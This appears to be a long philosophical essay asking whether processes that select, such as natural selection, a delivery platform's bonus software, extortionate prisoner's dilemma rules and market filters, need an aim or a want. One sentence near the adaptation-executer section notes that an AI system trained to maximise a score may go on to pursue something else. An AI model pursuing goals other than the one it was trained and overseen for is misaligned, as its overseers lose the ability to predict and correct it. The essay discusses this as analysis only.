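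Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini would accept most of this. In their replies to critics in the paperback edition, they agree that polar bears are white partly because white ones more often escaped notice. They call this natural history and deny only that a general theory of selection lies behind it. In *An Outline of the Fodor & Piattelli-Palmarini Argument against Natural Selection*, a sympathetic reconstruction, Hornstein (2010) also stresses that they allow causal explanations of individual cases. The difference between a theory and a collection of histories may matter a great deal for biology, but it matters much less for the platform, where the question is only whether this one process keeps schemes for one property and not for another.

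Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini conclude from the absence of a mind and of laws that something is wrong with talk of "selection for". People who think the platform has an aim can use the same dilemma to argue for a mind. They are convinced that the software does select for deliveries. Since no law of nature connects deliveries with the survival of bonus schemes, they conclude that there must be a mind, or something like one. If selection for needs neither a mind nor a special law, both conclusions lose their support.

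### Causes without a chooser

Several critics thought that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini had denied the difference between causes and correlations. The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher accused them of holding that, when two traits always occur together, there is "no fact of the matter" about which one causes reproductive success. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that this view is preposterous and that they never held it. They agree that one trait is the cause and that scientists can find out which, just as someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can try each one separately. But they argue that natural selection can't run experiments, look inside an animal or ask whoever built it. It can only respond to correlations between traits and reproduction, and these are identical for traits that always occur together.

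The rejoinder clears them of the charge but leaves them with a difficulty. If there is a fact about which trait causes reproductive success, and selection for a trait consists in that fact, then nothing has to work out which trait it is. The toy can't tell size from colour as a person can, yet the balls get through because of their size. Sober notes that geneticists can disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both, and see how the organisms fare. Although these scientists have minds, they discover a causal fact about a process that has none, and it was a fact before they looked.

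Much of the trouble comes from the word "distinguish", which can mean recognising a difference, which takes a mind or something like one, or responding differently to two things when they occur separately. Harnad (2009), in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, gives the example of a fox that is swift and has a smooth tail. If swiftness helps the fox get food and the tail merely comes with it, both traits will persist until some fox has one without the other, or until the tail becomes a burden. A biologist who wants to know sooner which trait helps has to experiment. Harnad regards this as ordinary science and not a problem for Darwin's theory.

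Fodor comes close to admitting a third option besides minds and laws. In a note to *Against Darwinism*, he discusses a version of Sober's toy in which round pebbles pass through round holes and all the round pebbles are red. He grants the intuition that the device sorts for shape, and attributes it to the device's construction, which lets only round pebbles through. He then argues that this concession doesn't extend to natural selection, because competition is essential to Darwinian selection, whereas the sorter would work just as well with a single pebble. That may make the sorter a poor model of evolution, but if a mechanism can settle what a device sorts for, then sorting for a property does not require a mind. Unlike the pebbles, the platform's schemes do compete, two at a time, but its software is also a mechanism that anyone with access to the code can inspect.

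#### Is selection for true by definition?

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini have a better objection to Sober's definition. Biologists say that traits spread because there was selection for them, and that there was selection for them because they caused reproductive success. If "there was selection for it" means "it caused reproductive success", the second claim explains nothing, just as John's being a bachelor doesn't explain his being an unmarried man.

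Sober accepts that nothing stands between the two, because they are the same thing, so he thinks it is a mistake to demand a mechanism connecting them. The explanation can still hold. Biologists want to explain why nearly all polar bears are white today, and the answer is that whiteness helped earlier bears leave more cubs and that cubs inherit their colour. This is a claim about history that could have been false, since the whole population might have become white by chance. Similarly, it is informative to learn that this year's bonus scheme is in force because schemes like it brought in more deliveries last year, even if "the software selected for deliveries" is only a short way of saying so.

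#### Are there laws of selection?

Sober also denies Fodor's claim that there are no laws of selection. His example is R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio. Suppose a population has 60 males and 40 females, which mate at random and produce 120 young. Since each of the young has one father and one mother, the males average two offspring each and the females three. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, a parent who produces only daughters can expect more grandchildren than one who produces only sons. So whenever males outnumber females in a population of this kind, there is selection for producing daughters. This holds even for populations that have never existed, and Fodor wanted a law in order to cover such cases.

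Sober thinks such models, carefully stated, are true a priori, so he doesn't mind if others refuse to call them laws. He also argues that dependence on context doesn't rule out laws, since the gravitational pull on the earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else, and there are still laws of gravity. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer that the law of gravity has variables only for masses and distances, whereas a law of selection would need one for every kind of creature and every kind of environment. They add that mathematical models only spell out the consequences of idealisations and don't reveal causes.

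Their answer has some force against a single law covering hearts, necks and webs, but less against Fisher's very simple model. In any case, Sober points out that one event can cause another even if no law is framed in the terms we use to describe them. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini themselves say that mud caused Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo and that this does not imply any laws about mud. Causal claims about bonus schemes don't seem to require laws about bonus schemes either.

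#### Rosenberg's reversal

Rosenberg (2012), in *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism*, thinks the biggest mistake is to suppose that there is any selection *for* traits in nature. On his view, there is only selection *against*. The environment passively filters out whatever falls below some local threshold, and everything else gets through, including traits that make no difference. These neutral traits are why selection against lacking a trait is not the same as selection for having it.

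This change of wording probably doesn't solve the problem. Rosenberg's example is the molecule in blood that carries oxygen and also reflects red light. He wants to say that there would be selection against a molecule that bound oxygen badly, but not against one that failed to reflect red light. But that separates two properties that always occur together, which Fodor said a mindless process couldn't do. Rosenberg answers that the laws of physics and chemistry, operating on local conditions, make the difference. That is a good answer, but it would work equally well for "selection for".

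Rosenberg's more radical move is to accept Fodor's argument and extend it to human minds. Fodor had argued that a frog's evolutionary history can't settle whether the frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, because in its pond the two are the same things and it gets the same number of meals either way. Brains are physical systems, and Rosenberg thinks their states could have got content only from natural selection and the similar process by which an animal learns from results. If neither process can single out flies, then no thought, in a frog or a human, is about flies and nothing else. Fodor takes this problem to show that Darwin was wrong, but Rosenberg concludes that thoughts are much less definite than the sentences we use to report them.

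If Rosenberg is right, the grandmother doesn't select for market value as cleanly as Fodor imagined, because nothing in her brain singles out market value from everything that might accompany it. Asking her wouldn't help, since her answer would be indefinite too. People would then differ less from mindless processes, because they would also lack definite criteria. Hornstein holds the more common view that a mind can represent an object under one description and not another, and that only Mother Nature's mind is a fantasy.

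Rosenberg's conclusion also seems stronger than the examples require. Causal differences distinguish oxygen from redness, because only oxygen plays a role in respiration. It is much harder to distinguish "fly" from "fly or airgun pellet" this way in a pond where no pellet has ever flown past, because the added alternative has never caused anything. So a mindless process can keep things for one of two properties that always go together, provided that the two have different effects. If they don't, there may be no answer to which property matters, for either the platform or the frog.

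### The two senses of "criterion"

The argument about the platform now looks weaker because "criterion" is ambiguous. It can mean a causal filter, which is whatever makes a process keep some things and drop others, like the holes in Sober's toy. It can also mean a standard that someone holds and tries to apply, like the grandmother's interest in what will sell.

If "criterion" means a filter, premise 2 is true, because nothing can keep balls for their size unless some feature of it responds to size. But premise 3 is then false, because a filter such as a hole doesn't need anyone to hold it. If "criterion" means a standard, premise 3 is true almost by definition, but premise 2 is false, because the toy keeps small balls without having a standard. The argument persuades only if the reader takes "criterion" to mean a filter in premise 2 and a standard in premise 3.

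A filter can select without a designer who had a standard. Nobody arranged the Arctic so that pale bears would catch more seals, yet it still filtered bears. The toy's maker presumably did have a standard when drilling the holes, and so did the engineers who wrote the platform's code, but that only explains how those particular filters came to exist.

The shift is easy to miss because the vocabulary of selection came from people who choose. Richard Lewontin, writing in the New York Review of Books, traces Darwin's "natural selection" to plant and animal breeders, who consciously pick the individuals they want to breed from. Darwin described natural selection as "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation, and scrutiny is something people do. In Harnad's view, breeding is a special case of a mindless process in which how well creatures survive and reproduce in their environment determines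 which traits the next generation inherits. Breeders are part of that environment, and are unusual only in having preferences.

This argument doesn't rule out a machine that holds a standard. Fodor says in a note that the grandmother needn't select intelligently or consciously, and could even be a robot, as long as she selects with an end in view. So the question is whether the platform's software has an end in view, and we can't infer that from the fact that it selects.

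The two kinds of criterion differ in what counts as a mistake. Suppose a small ball gets stuck because a hole is clogged with glue. The toy's owner can say that the toy went wrong, because the ball should have fallen through. If we judge only by the filter as it now is, nothing went wrong, because the hole was too narrow for the ball. Someone who holds a standard can misapply it, notice, and correct the mistake. The grandmother who sets aside a poor seller by accident will want to go back for it.

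### Ashby on selection and information

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, made a claim that resembles premise 2 but doesn't require the system to have a mind. According to the dictionary on the Principia Cybernetica Web, how much appropriate selection a system can perform depends on how much information it has, and with too little its decisions become arbitrary. Ashby was willing to define intelligence as "appropriate selection", according to the site's entry *Intelligence*, which adds that the choices must be better than chance.

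The claim can be stated precisely in bits. One bit is the information given by the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking the best of eight schemes takes three bits, because three such answers can narrow eight down to one. The platform compares two schemes each week to find which is better, so it can learn at most one bit a week, or 52 a year.

In practice it learns less. Suppose each scheme is equally likely to be the better one beforehand, and that the delivery count points to the right one only three times out of four, because chance also affects how many orders each half of the riders completes. The information that the count gives about which scheme is better is then

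1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits.

A year of such weeks yields about 10 bits instead of 52. The formula would give zero bits if the count were right half the time, which is no better than chance, and one bit if it were always right. More riders, longer trials or schemes that differ more would bring the weekly figure closer to one bit.

Ashby's claim therefore supports a weaker version of the selection argument. If a process selects better than chance, something must carry information about what makes an option better, but it doesn't need to understand anything. The delivery count carries this information for the platform, and the difference in how many seals pale and dark bears catch carries it for polar bears.

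However, the claim does not establish what a process selects for. Information in this sense depends on correlation, so if hours and deliveries always rose and fell together, the delivery count would carry exactly as much information about hours as about deliveries. The word "appropriate" also requires a standard. In a passage from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), reproduced in *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems*, Ashby describes organisms as the product of two billion years in which the forms that couldn't survive disappeared. Survival serves as the standard there only because it determines which forms remain to be observed. A manager who cared about riders' sleep could use the same delivery count, with the same 0.19 bits a week, to find the schemes she should abolish.

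### Deliveries or hours?

On the platform, the schemes that bring more deliveries also keep riders out longer. A year's records would show both figures rising, so no one could tell from the records alone whether the software had been selecting for deliveries or for hours. Sober's treatment of hearts suggests finding or making schemes in which one rises without the other.

One such scheme might pay riders extra for quick drop-offs at dinner time, so that they complete more orders and go home earlier. Another might pay them to stay logged in between three and five in the morning, when almost nobody orders, so that they sleep through lunch and miss those orders. The software selects for deliveries if it keeps the first scheme and drops the second, and for hours if it does the reverse. Given the rule in its code, we can be confident that it would keep the first. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini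 could hardly object to reading the code, because they recommend taking a system apart to see what operates inside it as one way to find causes.

The result needs careful interpretation. A heart's thumping does nothing for an animal's survival, but riders who stay out later complete more orders, and the software keeps the scheme because of those extra orders. So in schemes that work by keeping riders out, there has been selection for longer hours too on Sober's definition, just as there was selection for pumping blood because it keeps animals alive. The experiment shows that the software keeps long hours only where they lead to deliveries. The equivalent of thumping is the riders' tiredness, which is a side effect.

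A causal chain can have several steps without anyone having planned them. A polar bear's white fur helps it blend in, which helps it catch seals, which helps it raise cubs. So although the hours and the deliveries look a lot like a means and an end, that structure alone doesn't show that the software wants deliveries or intends the hours as a means to them.

The software selects for recorded deliveries, and for actual deliveries only as long as the records track them. Normally the two agree. But suppose a fault makes the database count an order twice whenever the rider carries it in two bags, and one scheme happens to encourage riders to use two bags. The software would keep that scheme even if fewer customers got their dinner. The managers, who presumably care about the meals, would call this a fault and repair it. Their reaction is good evidence that they hold a standard. The software's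 failure to respond to the fault is some evidence that it doesn't hold one, though a person given wrong figures can also carry on for years without noticing.

### Whose criterion is a written target?

Unlike the Arctic, the platform has a written criterion, in the form of a line of code that makes the machine keep the scheme with the higher total. This might seem to rescue the argument, because it's natural to think that a written target must be somebody's.

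The criterion in the code was usually somebody's standard when it was written. An engineer typed the line because the company wanted more deliveries, so the standard was the company's, her manager's or her own. But the code and the standard can differ. The company might decide that it cares about profit and forget to change the code. The engineer might have meant to count completed orders but typed the name of a column that holds accepted ones. Or she might have copied the procedure from another project, where somebody had chosen deliveries for reasons that no longer apply. In each case the software still sorts schemes by that line, though nobody at the company holds the standard it seems to express.

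A written target can also have no effect on which schemes survive. For example, a comment at the top of the file might read "maximise rider wellbeing" while the code below it compares deliveries. Writing a target down is therefore neither necessary for a filter, as the polar bears show, nor enough to make one.

Given what separates a standard from a filter, the target might count as the software's own if the software treated the line as something it could get wrong. A more elaborate version might go beyond the weekly comparison by checking the database against customers' receipts, discovering the two-bag fault, and reversing the decisions that depended on it. A sceptic could say that the receipts are only a second filter placed over the first, and that a third would be no different. But a person's second thoughts may also consist of one process in the brain correcting another, and few sceptics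 want to conclude that people hold no standards. This difficulty doesn't arise for the invented platform, which makes only the weekly comparison.

In the tax system, many people hold standards, so there is no simple answer to whose standard decides. Imagine a deduction for commuting costs that survives twenty budgets. Some legislators vote for it because it helps rural workers, others because employers like it, and others because repealing it would lose them a marginal seat. We can ask the people involved, as Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini suggest for breeders, but we'll get three answers. We can also ask the causal question of what change would have ended the deduction. If it survived when the rural workers moved to town, but a shift in the marginal seats ended it within a year, then the legislature had been selecting for safe seats, even though many of its members could truthfully say that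 this was never their reason.

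## How steering can happen without any want

If selecting doesn't prove an aim, adaptation could instead explain why incentive designers so reliably get the same results. Behaviour somewhere in the system shifts in response to feedback until it settles on what is rewarded, and nobody needs to want the outcome. Abel and colleagues argued that what counts as adapting depends on the reference frame. The shift can happen when people adjust to a fixed rule, when a learner changes its own behaviour as results come in, or when no individual changes but those who do badly drop out.

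### A fixed rule that makes yielding pay

In the usual version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player scores 3 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. Press and Dyson give an example of an extortionate rule that consists of just four probabilities. A player who uses it cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated in the previous round, 1/2 if only she did, 7/26 if only her opponent did, and 0 if both defected.

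Suppose her opponent always defects. She may cooperate for a few rounds, but sooner or later she defects too, and from then on each of them gets 1.

Now suppose he always cooperates. After a round of mutual cooperation, she defects 2 times in 13. After a round in which she exploited him, she returns to cooperating 7 times in 26. In the long run she switches in each direction equally often, so they both cooperate in 7 rounds out of 11 and she exploits him in the other 4. He averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. She gets the same 21/11 from the cooperative rounds plus 5 × 4/11 from the rest, for a total of 41/11, or about 3.73.

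So he nearly doubles his score by cooperating, although he would get 3 if she cooperated too. If he tosses a coin in each round instead, he averages about 1.52 and she averages about 2.56. In both cases, her gain over the 1 they would each get from mutual defection is exactly three times his.

That factor of three holds whatever he does. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives an elementary proof that is easy to follow with these numbers.

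| This round | Her chance of cooperating next | Change from this round | Her gain over 1, minus three times his |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only she cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only he cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column shows the change from her move in this round, counted as 1 if she cooperated and 0 if she defected, to her chance of cooperating in the next. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because her rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. Every number in the last column is 26 times the number beside it, so the last column also averages zero. Her average gain is therefore three times his. The proof doesn't depend on what he is trying to do. Remembering more of the game than she does doesn't help him either, since Press and Dyson show that any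 strategy with a longer memory does exactly as well against her as some strategy with a short one.

She can also demand a different multiple, χ, of his gain. The best scores available are then (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) for her and (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ) for him. As χ grows, her best score approaches 13/3 and his approaches 1, so he has less and less reason to cooperate. If χ is 1, both can get 3. One of the rules with a factor of 1 is tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move and won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. Like the extortionate rule, tit for tat is a set of four probabilities, in this case 1, 0, 1 and 0, and it equalises the scores by the same arithmetic. Many readers took its success as support for fairness, but there is no more reason to call tit for tat fair-minded than to call the extortionate rule greedy.

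The rule can steer an opponent only if he discovers that yielding raises his score. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent who repeatedly made whatever small change to his strategy would raise his score, against a rule with a factor of 5. They ran the simulation ten times, varying how easily he could change different parts of his strategy. He always ended up with the scores that go with full cooperation, 1.59 for him and 3.94 for the player using the rule. They have not proved that this always happens, though a much larger number of trials gave the same result. Only the opponent searches in these simulations. The rule's four numbers never change, and they contain no description of the outcome they lead to.

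She gains by watching him only if he thinks she might relent. He may then refuse to cooperate, even though this hurts them both, in the hope that she will demand less. Press and Dyson advise her to stay and watch for this. If she has already left, his refusal can't change what she demands.

With another family of rules, a player can hold her opponent's score at any value between 1 and 3, whatever he does. By slowly switching between these rules, she could reward him for some arbitrary property of his last 1,000 moves, and so train him to do almost anything. But we can ask again whether whatever does the switching has an aim.

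### Extortion in evolving populations

An extortionate rule never scores less than its opponent in the long run, but that doesn't guarantee it will take over a population. When two players use the rule above against each other, sooner or later both defect in the same round, and then neither ever cooperates again. Such a rule meets copies of itself more often as it spreads.

Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, study a score-fixing rule that holds every opponent to an average of 2. The score-fixer averages about 2.45 against "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, so it wins every long match. But win-stay players get 3 when they meet each other, while score-fixers get only 2 among themselves. In the model, win-stay players drive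 the score-fixers to extinction even when the win-stay players start as only a tenth of the population.

Computer tournaments suggest the same thing. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran about 45,600 tournaments with random line-ups from a library of 195 strategies. Rules like Press and Dyson's typically did poorly, because a tournament rewards total score rather than the number of opponents beaten. No strategy did well in every kind of tournament. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), an earlier study of a large strategy library, reports that strategies with longer memories can outperform those with short ones. Press and Dyson's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to two players rather than a larger group.

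Extortion, a strategy for taking an unfair share, can change where a population ends up. Among players who always defect, an extortioner does no worse than anyone else, so extortion can spread by chance. Cooperative strategies, which could not have got started among pure defectors, can then replace it. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) tested this by banning all strategies close to extortion from its simulations. Average payoffs fell at every population size, and large populations almost never became cooperative. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that populations that begin with extortion tend to move on to generous rules, which forgive defectors and let them score more. So extortion helps to make everyone better off, though extortioners have no such aim.

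Extortion can last if the extortioners and their victims belong to different populations, since the extortioners never meet each other. In their 2012 paper, Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the faster-evolving microbes that live inside them. The microbes quickly adapted to whatever their hosts did, and over time the hosts evolved extortionate rules. With the numbers the researchers chose, the hosts ended up with more than 90 per cent of the surplus. The researchers call this "an evolutionary kind of mechanism design". Nobody designed these incentives, unlike in the case of the energy authority that had to choose a fuel for Alice and Bob, or even that of the player who goes to lunch.

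### People who face the rule

Human opponents don't adapt as smoothly as simulated ones. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds of the game against computer programs. Nobody told the students whether their opponent was a person or a machine. Some programs were extortionate, and the harshest enforced the same factor of three as the rule above. Others were generous and never scored more than the student.

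Full cooperation was the most profitable reply to both kinds of program, but the students cooperated in only 34 per cent of rounds against the extortionate programs, compared with 68 per cent against the generous ones. As a result, the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones. A student who cooperated less against an extortionate program lost some money, but cost the program about 2.6 times as much. In a questionnaire afterwards, more than half of the students said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. They may also have needed more time to learn which replies earned the most. But the two kinds of program were equally complicated, so slow learning alone can't easily explain why the students cooperated so much more with the generous ones.

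Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested both explanations with 256 students. They told half the students that their opponent was a computer, and they let half play 500 rounds instead of 60. The generous program did better among students who weren't told, even over 500 rounds. Among students who were told but played only 60 rounds, the two programs did about equally well. Extortion won only when students were told and played 500 rounds, averaging 2.94 a round against 2.26 for generosity. In that group, cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 per cent in the first hundred rounds to 76 per cent in the last hundred.

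Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine than from another person. If so, the rule steers people best when they believe that nobody is making a demand. The four probabilities are the same either way, so the difference comes from what the students believe about their opponent. The experiment doesn't show which belief matters, because a student told that the opponent is a computer may conclude that it has no intentions or that it will never give in. Wang and colleagues leave open whether students would respond the same way to a person they knew was following a fixed strategy.

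People also try extortion. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that it succeeded only in games where it could be part of a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. In other games, the attempts caused cooperation to break down. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, where some players had more power than others, the powerful players averaged 27.1 cents if they were extortionate and 22.1 cents if they weren't. The extortioners in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* did not become more cooperative when their partners punished them by defecting, even though extortion paid only because of an extra €10 bonus. Presumably these people wanted the larger share or the bonus.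 But their play resembled that of a program with no wants, so the pattern of play alone is poor evidence of whether a player wants anything.

### Learning from consequences

Unlike the fixed strategy, the delivery platform changes its behaviour in response to results, so Skinner's theory applies to it. *Selection by Consequences* describes two kinds of selection besides natural selection. In operant conditioning, an individual's actions become more or less frequent depending on what has followed them. The other kind works on cultures, whose practices survive because of their effects on the group. Skinner thought that a species that learns quickly needs less inborn behaviour, so operant conditioning can partly replace natural selection.

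Suppose a rider earns well one Friday night and goes out again the next Friday. Skinner's explanation refers only to the past. Going out on a Friday was followed by money, so she did it more often. Most people would say instead that she goes out to earn money, which seems to explain her behavior by something that hasn't happened yet. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* describes Skinner's form of explanation as the one evolutionary biologists use, and notes that it is also called "historical explanation".

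Skinner's best-known demonstration that consequences can shape behaviour without any insight dates from 1948, when he fed hungry pigeons at regular intervals regardless of what they did. Most developed odd rituals. One turned anticlockwise around the cage between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. Skinner thought that whatever a bird happened to be doing when food arrived became more frequent, so the next delivery was more likely to strengthen it again. John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and found that much of the behaviour just before feeding was ordinary pecking, so the rituals may owe less to coincidence than Skinner thought. But the delivery platform could certainly acquire a ritual in the way he described. If one half of the riders happened to complete more orders in a week when their scheme paid a bonus for odd-numbered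 orders, the software would keep the bonus even though it hadn't caused the increase.

Skinner extended the argument to people. If he is right, the riders don't want money any more than the software wants deliveries. In a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 4*, he says that people resist his view of human behaviour because it "has no place for a person as an initiating agent".

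This is a serious drawback in an explanation that was supposed to distinguish the software from people, and it isn't clear that Skinner meant to accept it. *Adaptation, Teleology, and Selection by Consequences* quotes a later remark of his that "operant behavior is the field of intention, purpose, and expectation", which his science treats as the theory of evolution treated another kind of purpose. The remark could mean that purposes don't exist, or that they do exist and consist in being shaped by consequences.

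Skinner's theory also has difficulty with new situations. Dennett pointed out in an essay on Skinner that a man who has never been robbed will hand over his wallet when someone threatens him, although no past reward has strengthened this response. Likewise, a rider who reads on Thursday that the company will pay double on Sunday morning can set her alarm, even if she has never worked on a Sunday. Skinner could answer that she has been rewarded for following similar notices. But the new notice resembles the old ones mainly in what it means, so this answer relies on the kind of understanding it was supposed to replace. The platform's software has to try a scheme before it can respond to the results, so Skinner's theory fits the software better than it fits the riders.

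#### Executing adaptations

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argue that organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Fitness is, roughly, success in leaving descendants. Natural selection gives organisms particular traits and habits because these increased their ancestors' fitness, but the organisms just do what they are built to do, without trying to increase their own fitness.

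The difference between steering toward a result and wanting it shows when circumstances change. People evolved a liking for sweet food when sugar was scarce and usually came with other nutrients, and they still like it in a supermarket, where it makes them ill. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described how a greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled out of the nest. She reaches over it and draws it back with the underside of her bill. If someone takes the egg away halfway through, she often keeps drawing her bill back to the nest. Anyone who had seen only successful retrievals would probably have said that she was trying to save her egg. Perhaps she was at the start, but the movement doesn't depend on the egg still being there.

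This shows that a process can select for one thing and produce something that pursues another, or nothing at all. A person who likes sugar wants sugar, but she need not want descendants, even though the liking was selected because it helped her ancestors have them. Similarly, engineers can train an AI system to maximize a score, and the trained system may go on to do something else.

The delivery platform's weekly comparison selects for deliveries, but this doesn't make deliveries the aim of any scheme that survives. A bonus scheme is a table of payments. It will go on paying extra after nine o'clock during a transport strike, when there are no customers to serve, much as the goose goes on pulling. The goose is a worse comparison for the platform as a whole, because the software around the scheme may eventually drop it.

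### Survival without foresight

In the cases so far, someone or something adjusts to what is rewarded. The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that steering doesn't require even this. Economists usually assumed that firms maximise profit. Alchian objected that when a firm can't foresee the results of its choices, each choice has a range of possible profits, so "choose the one with the maximum profit" isn't a definite instruction. But the firms that happen to make profits stay in business and the others close. After a while, the remaining firms do more or less what profit-maximisers would have done, whatever their owners were thinking.

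Alchian illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago and pick their roads at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the travellers will be a day later, even though they chose without foresight. If someone moves the petrol to another road, travellers stranded on that road can start again, so the traffic shifts although no traveller has changed route. Similarly, Alchian says, plants grow towards the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster, not because the plants want to be there.

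By this argument, incentives can steer people who don't respond to them at all. Suppose a legislature taxes petrol heavily and every delivery firm carries on as before. The firms that use vans fail, and those that happened to use bicycles survive. A year later, most deliveries go by bicycle, just as they would if every manager had responded to the tax.

Something similar could happen inside the legislature. Suppose no member cares about the deduction for commuting costs and each votes on a hunch, but those who vote to abolish it tend to lose their seats. After a few elections, nearly all the members will have hunches in favour of it. The deduction will be as secure as if a powerful group had been protecting it, even though no member planned to protect it.

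Alchian recognised that a firm survives by doing better than its actual rivals, so the filter can't be relied on to find the best possible practice. Sidney Winter (1964) added that the filter also needs firms to behave consistently over time. If a firm that did well by luck does something else next year, its survival doesn't preserve what made it succeed. In the legislature, the filter works only if members keep their hunches from one vote to the next. Alchian expected real managers to copy successful firms and to experiment. He used the extreme case of blind businesses to show how much an economist could predict without assuming any of that.

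#### Traders who bid at random

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder described an experiment that comes close to the extreme case in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993). In their market, each buyer had a value for the goods and each seller had a cost. Buyers and sellers could call out bids and asking prices at any time, and a trade took place when a bid met an asking price. Gode and Sunder compared human traders with computer programs that made random offers. The programs did not observe the market, remember anything or try to make a profit.

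Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, which is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. If a seller whose cost is 60 sells to a buyer who values the item at 100, the gain is 40, and the price affects only how they divide it. But if a seller whose cost is 150 sells to a buyer who values the item at 40, together they lose 110. Programs that could offer any price made many trades of this second kind and averaged a little under 80 per cent efficiency. They then stopped the programs from making offers that would lose them money, so a buyer who valued the item at 100 could bid any amount up to 100. Efficiency rose to almost 99 per cent, about the same as the human traders achieved.

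This simple restriction prevents anyone from trading at a loss. Buyers who value the goods highly can make higher random bids, and sellers with low costs can make lower random offers, so both are more likely to trade. The total gain is close to the maximum, even though the programs have no wants and nothing in the market selects the successful ones. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten later showed that prices in such markets approach the level predicted by economic theory only if the supply and demand curves have a suitable shape. Random traders can therefore do worse on other measures, such as price, than on total gain.

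People invented this kind of auction, and Gode and Sunder decided to forbid losses. But the rules, like the grid of fuels for Alice and Bob, work without their designers' aims, and in this case the traders don't need aims either.

### When a history of selection makes a want

Some philosophers accept that consequences shaped the rider's behaviour, and say that this is how she came to have a want. Their view, teleosemantics, holds that what a mental state is about, or what it is a desire for, depends on what the state was selected to do. They therefore reject an assumption behind all the explanations above, that if either adaptation or a want explains a behaviour, the other isn't needed.

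Millikan developed a detailed version in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). She starts by defining a thing's functions as the effects its ancestors had that led to things of its kind being copied, and so explain why it exists. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function, because sperm exist today only thanks to the few that did. A thing can fail to perform its function in this sense. A heart that doesn't pump blood is defective, even if nobody has ever looked at it or wanted it to pump.

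This helps with a difficulty from the argument about criteria. When a ball sticks in a hole clogged with glue, the toy has gone wrong only if someone had a standard for it, whereas a diseased heart has gone wrong even if nobody had a standard for it. So there can be something between a mere filter and a standard that a person holds. Fodor doubts that selection can single out one of two traits that always go together. His doubts apply here too, since they would make functions as indefinite as "selection for".

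A desire requires more than a function, since a heart has the function of pumping blood but doesn't want to pump. Millikan adds that a desire has to be a representation, which one part of a system produces and another part uses. A honeybee's dance, for example, corresponds to the direction and distance of nectar, and the bees that watch it use it to fly there. The dance both represents where the nectar is and directs other bees to it. A desire, on Millikan's account, is an inner state with the second of these roles. Its function is to get the systems that use it to bring about a certain state of affairs, which is what the desire is for. It can have this function even if it is hardly ever satisfied.

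Dretske's account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) is stricter about which histories count. A young jay eats a monarch butterfly, gets sick, and afterward avoids butterflies with that pattern. Something in its brain already responded to the pattern, and learning connected this inner state to avoidance because of what the state indicated. Dretske concludes that the jay now avoids the butterfly partly because of what its inner state means. What a bird learns also depends on what affects it as a reward or a punishment. A hungry animal, for example, learns more from food than a full one does. Dretske locates desire in this part of the explanation.

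Dretske doesn't think inherited behaviour has reasons of this sort. Sober had imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission test explains why the room contains only children who read that well, but not why any particular child can read that well. In the same way, Dretske argues, natural selection explains why there are only geese with a certain reflex, but an individual goose has it because of her genes. What the reflex was good for doesn't make her use it. The jay, by contrast, changed during its own life because of what happened to it.

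Teleosemantics therefore counts most strongly against the explanation from learning. If Millikan or Dretske is right, a psychologist who traces a rider's Friday habits to past pay has described where the rider's desire for money came from, but hasn't shown that the rider has no such desire. This also supports the second reading of Skinner's remark about purpose.

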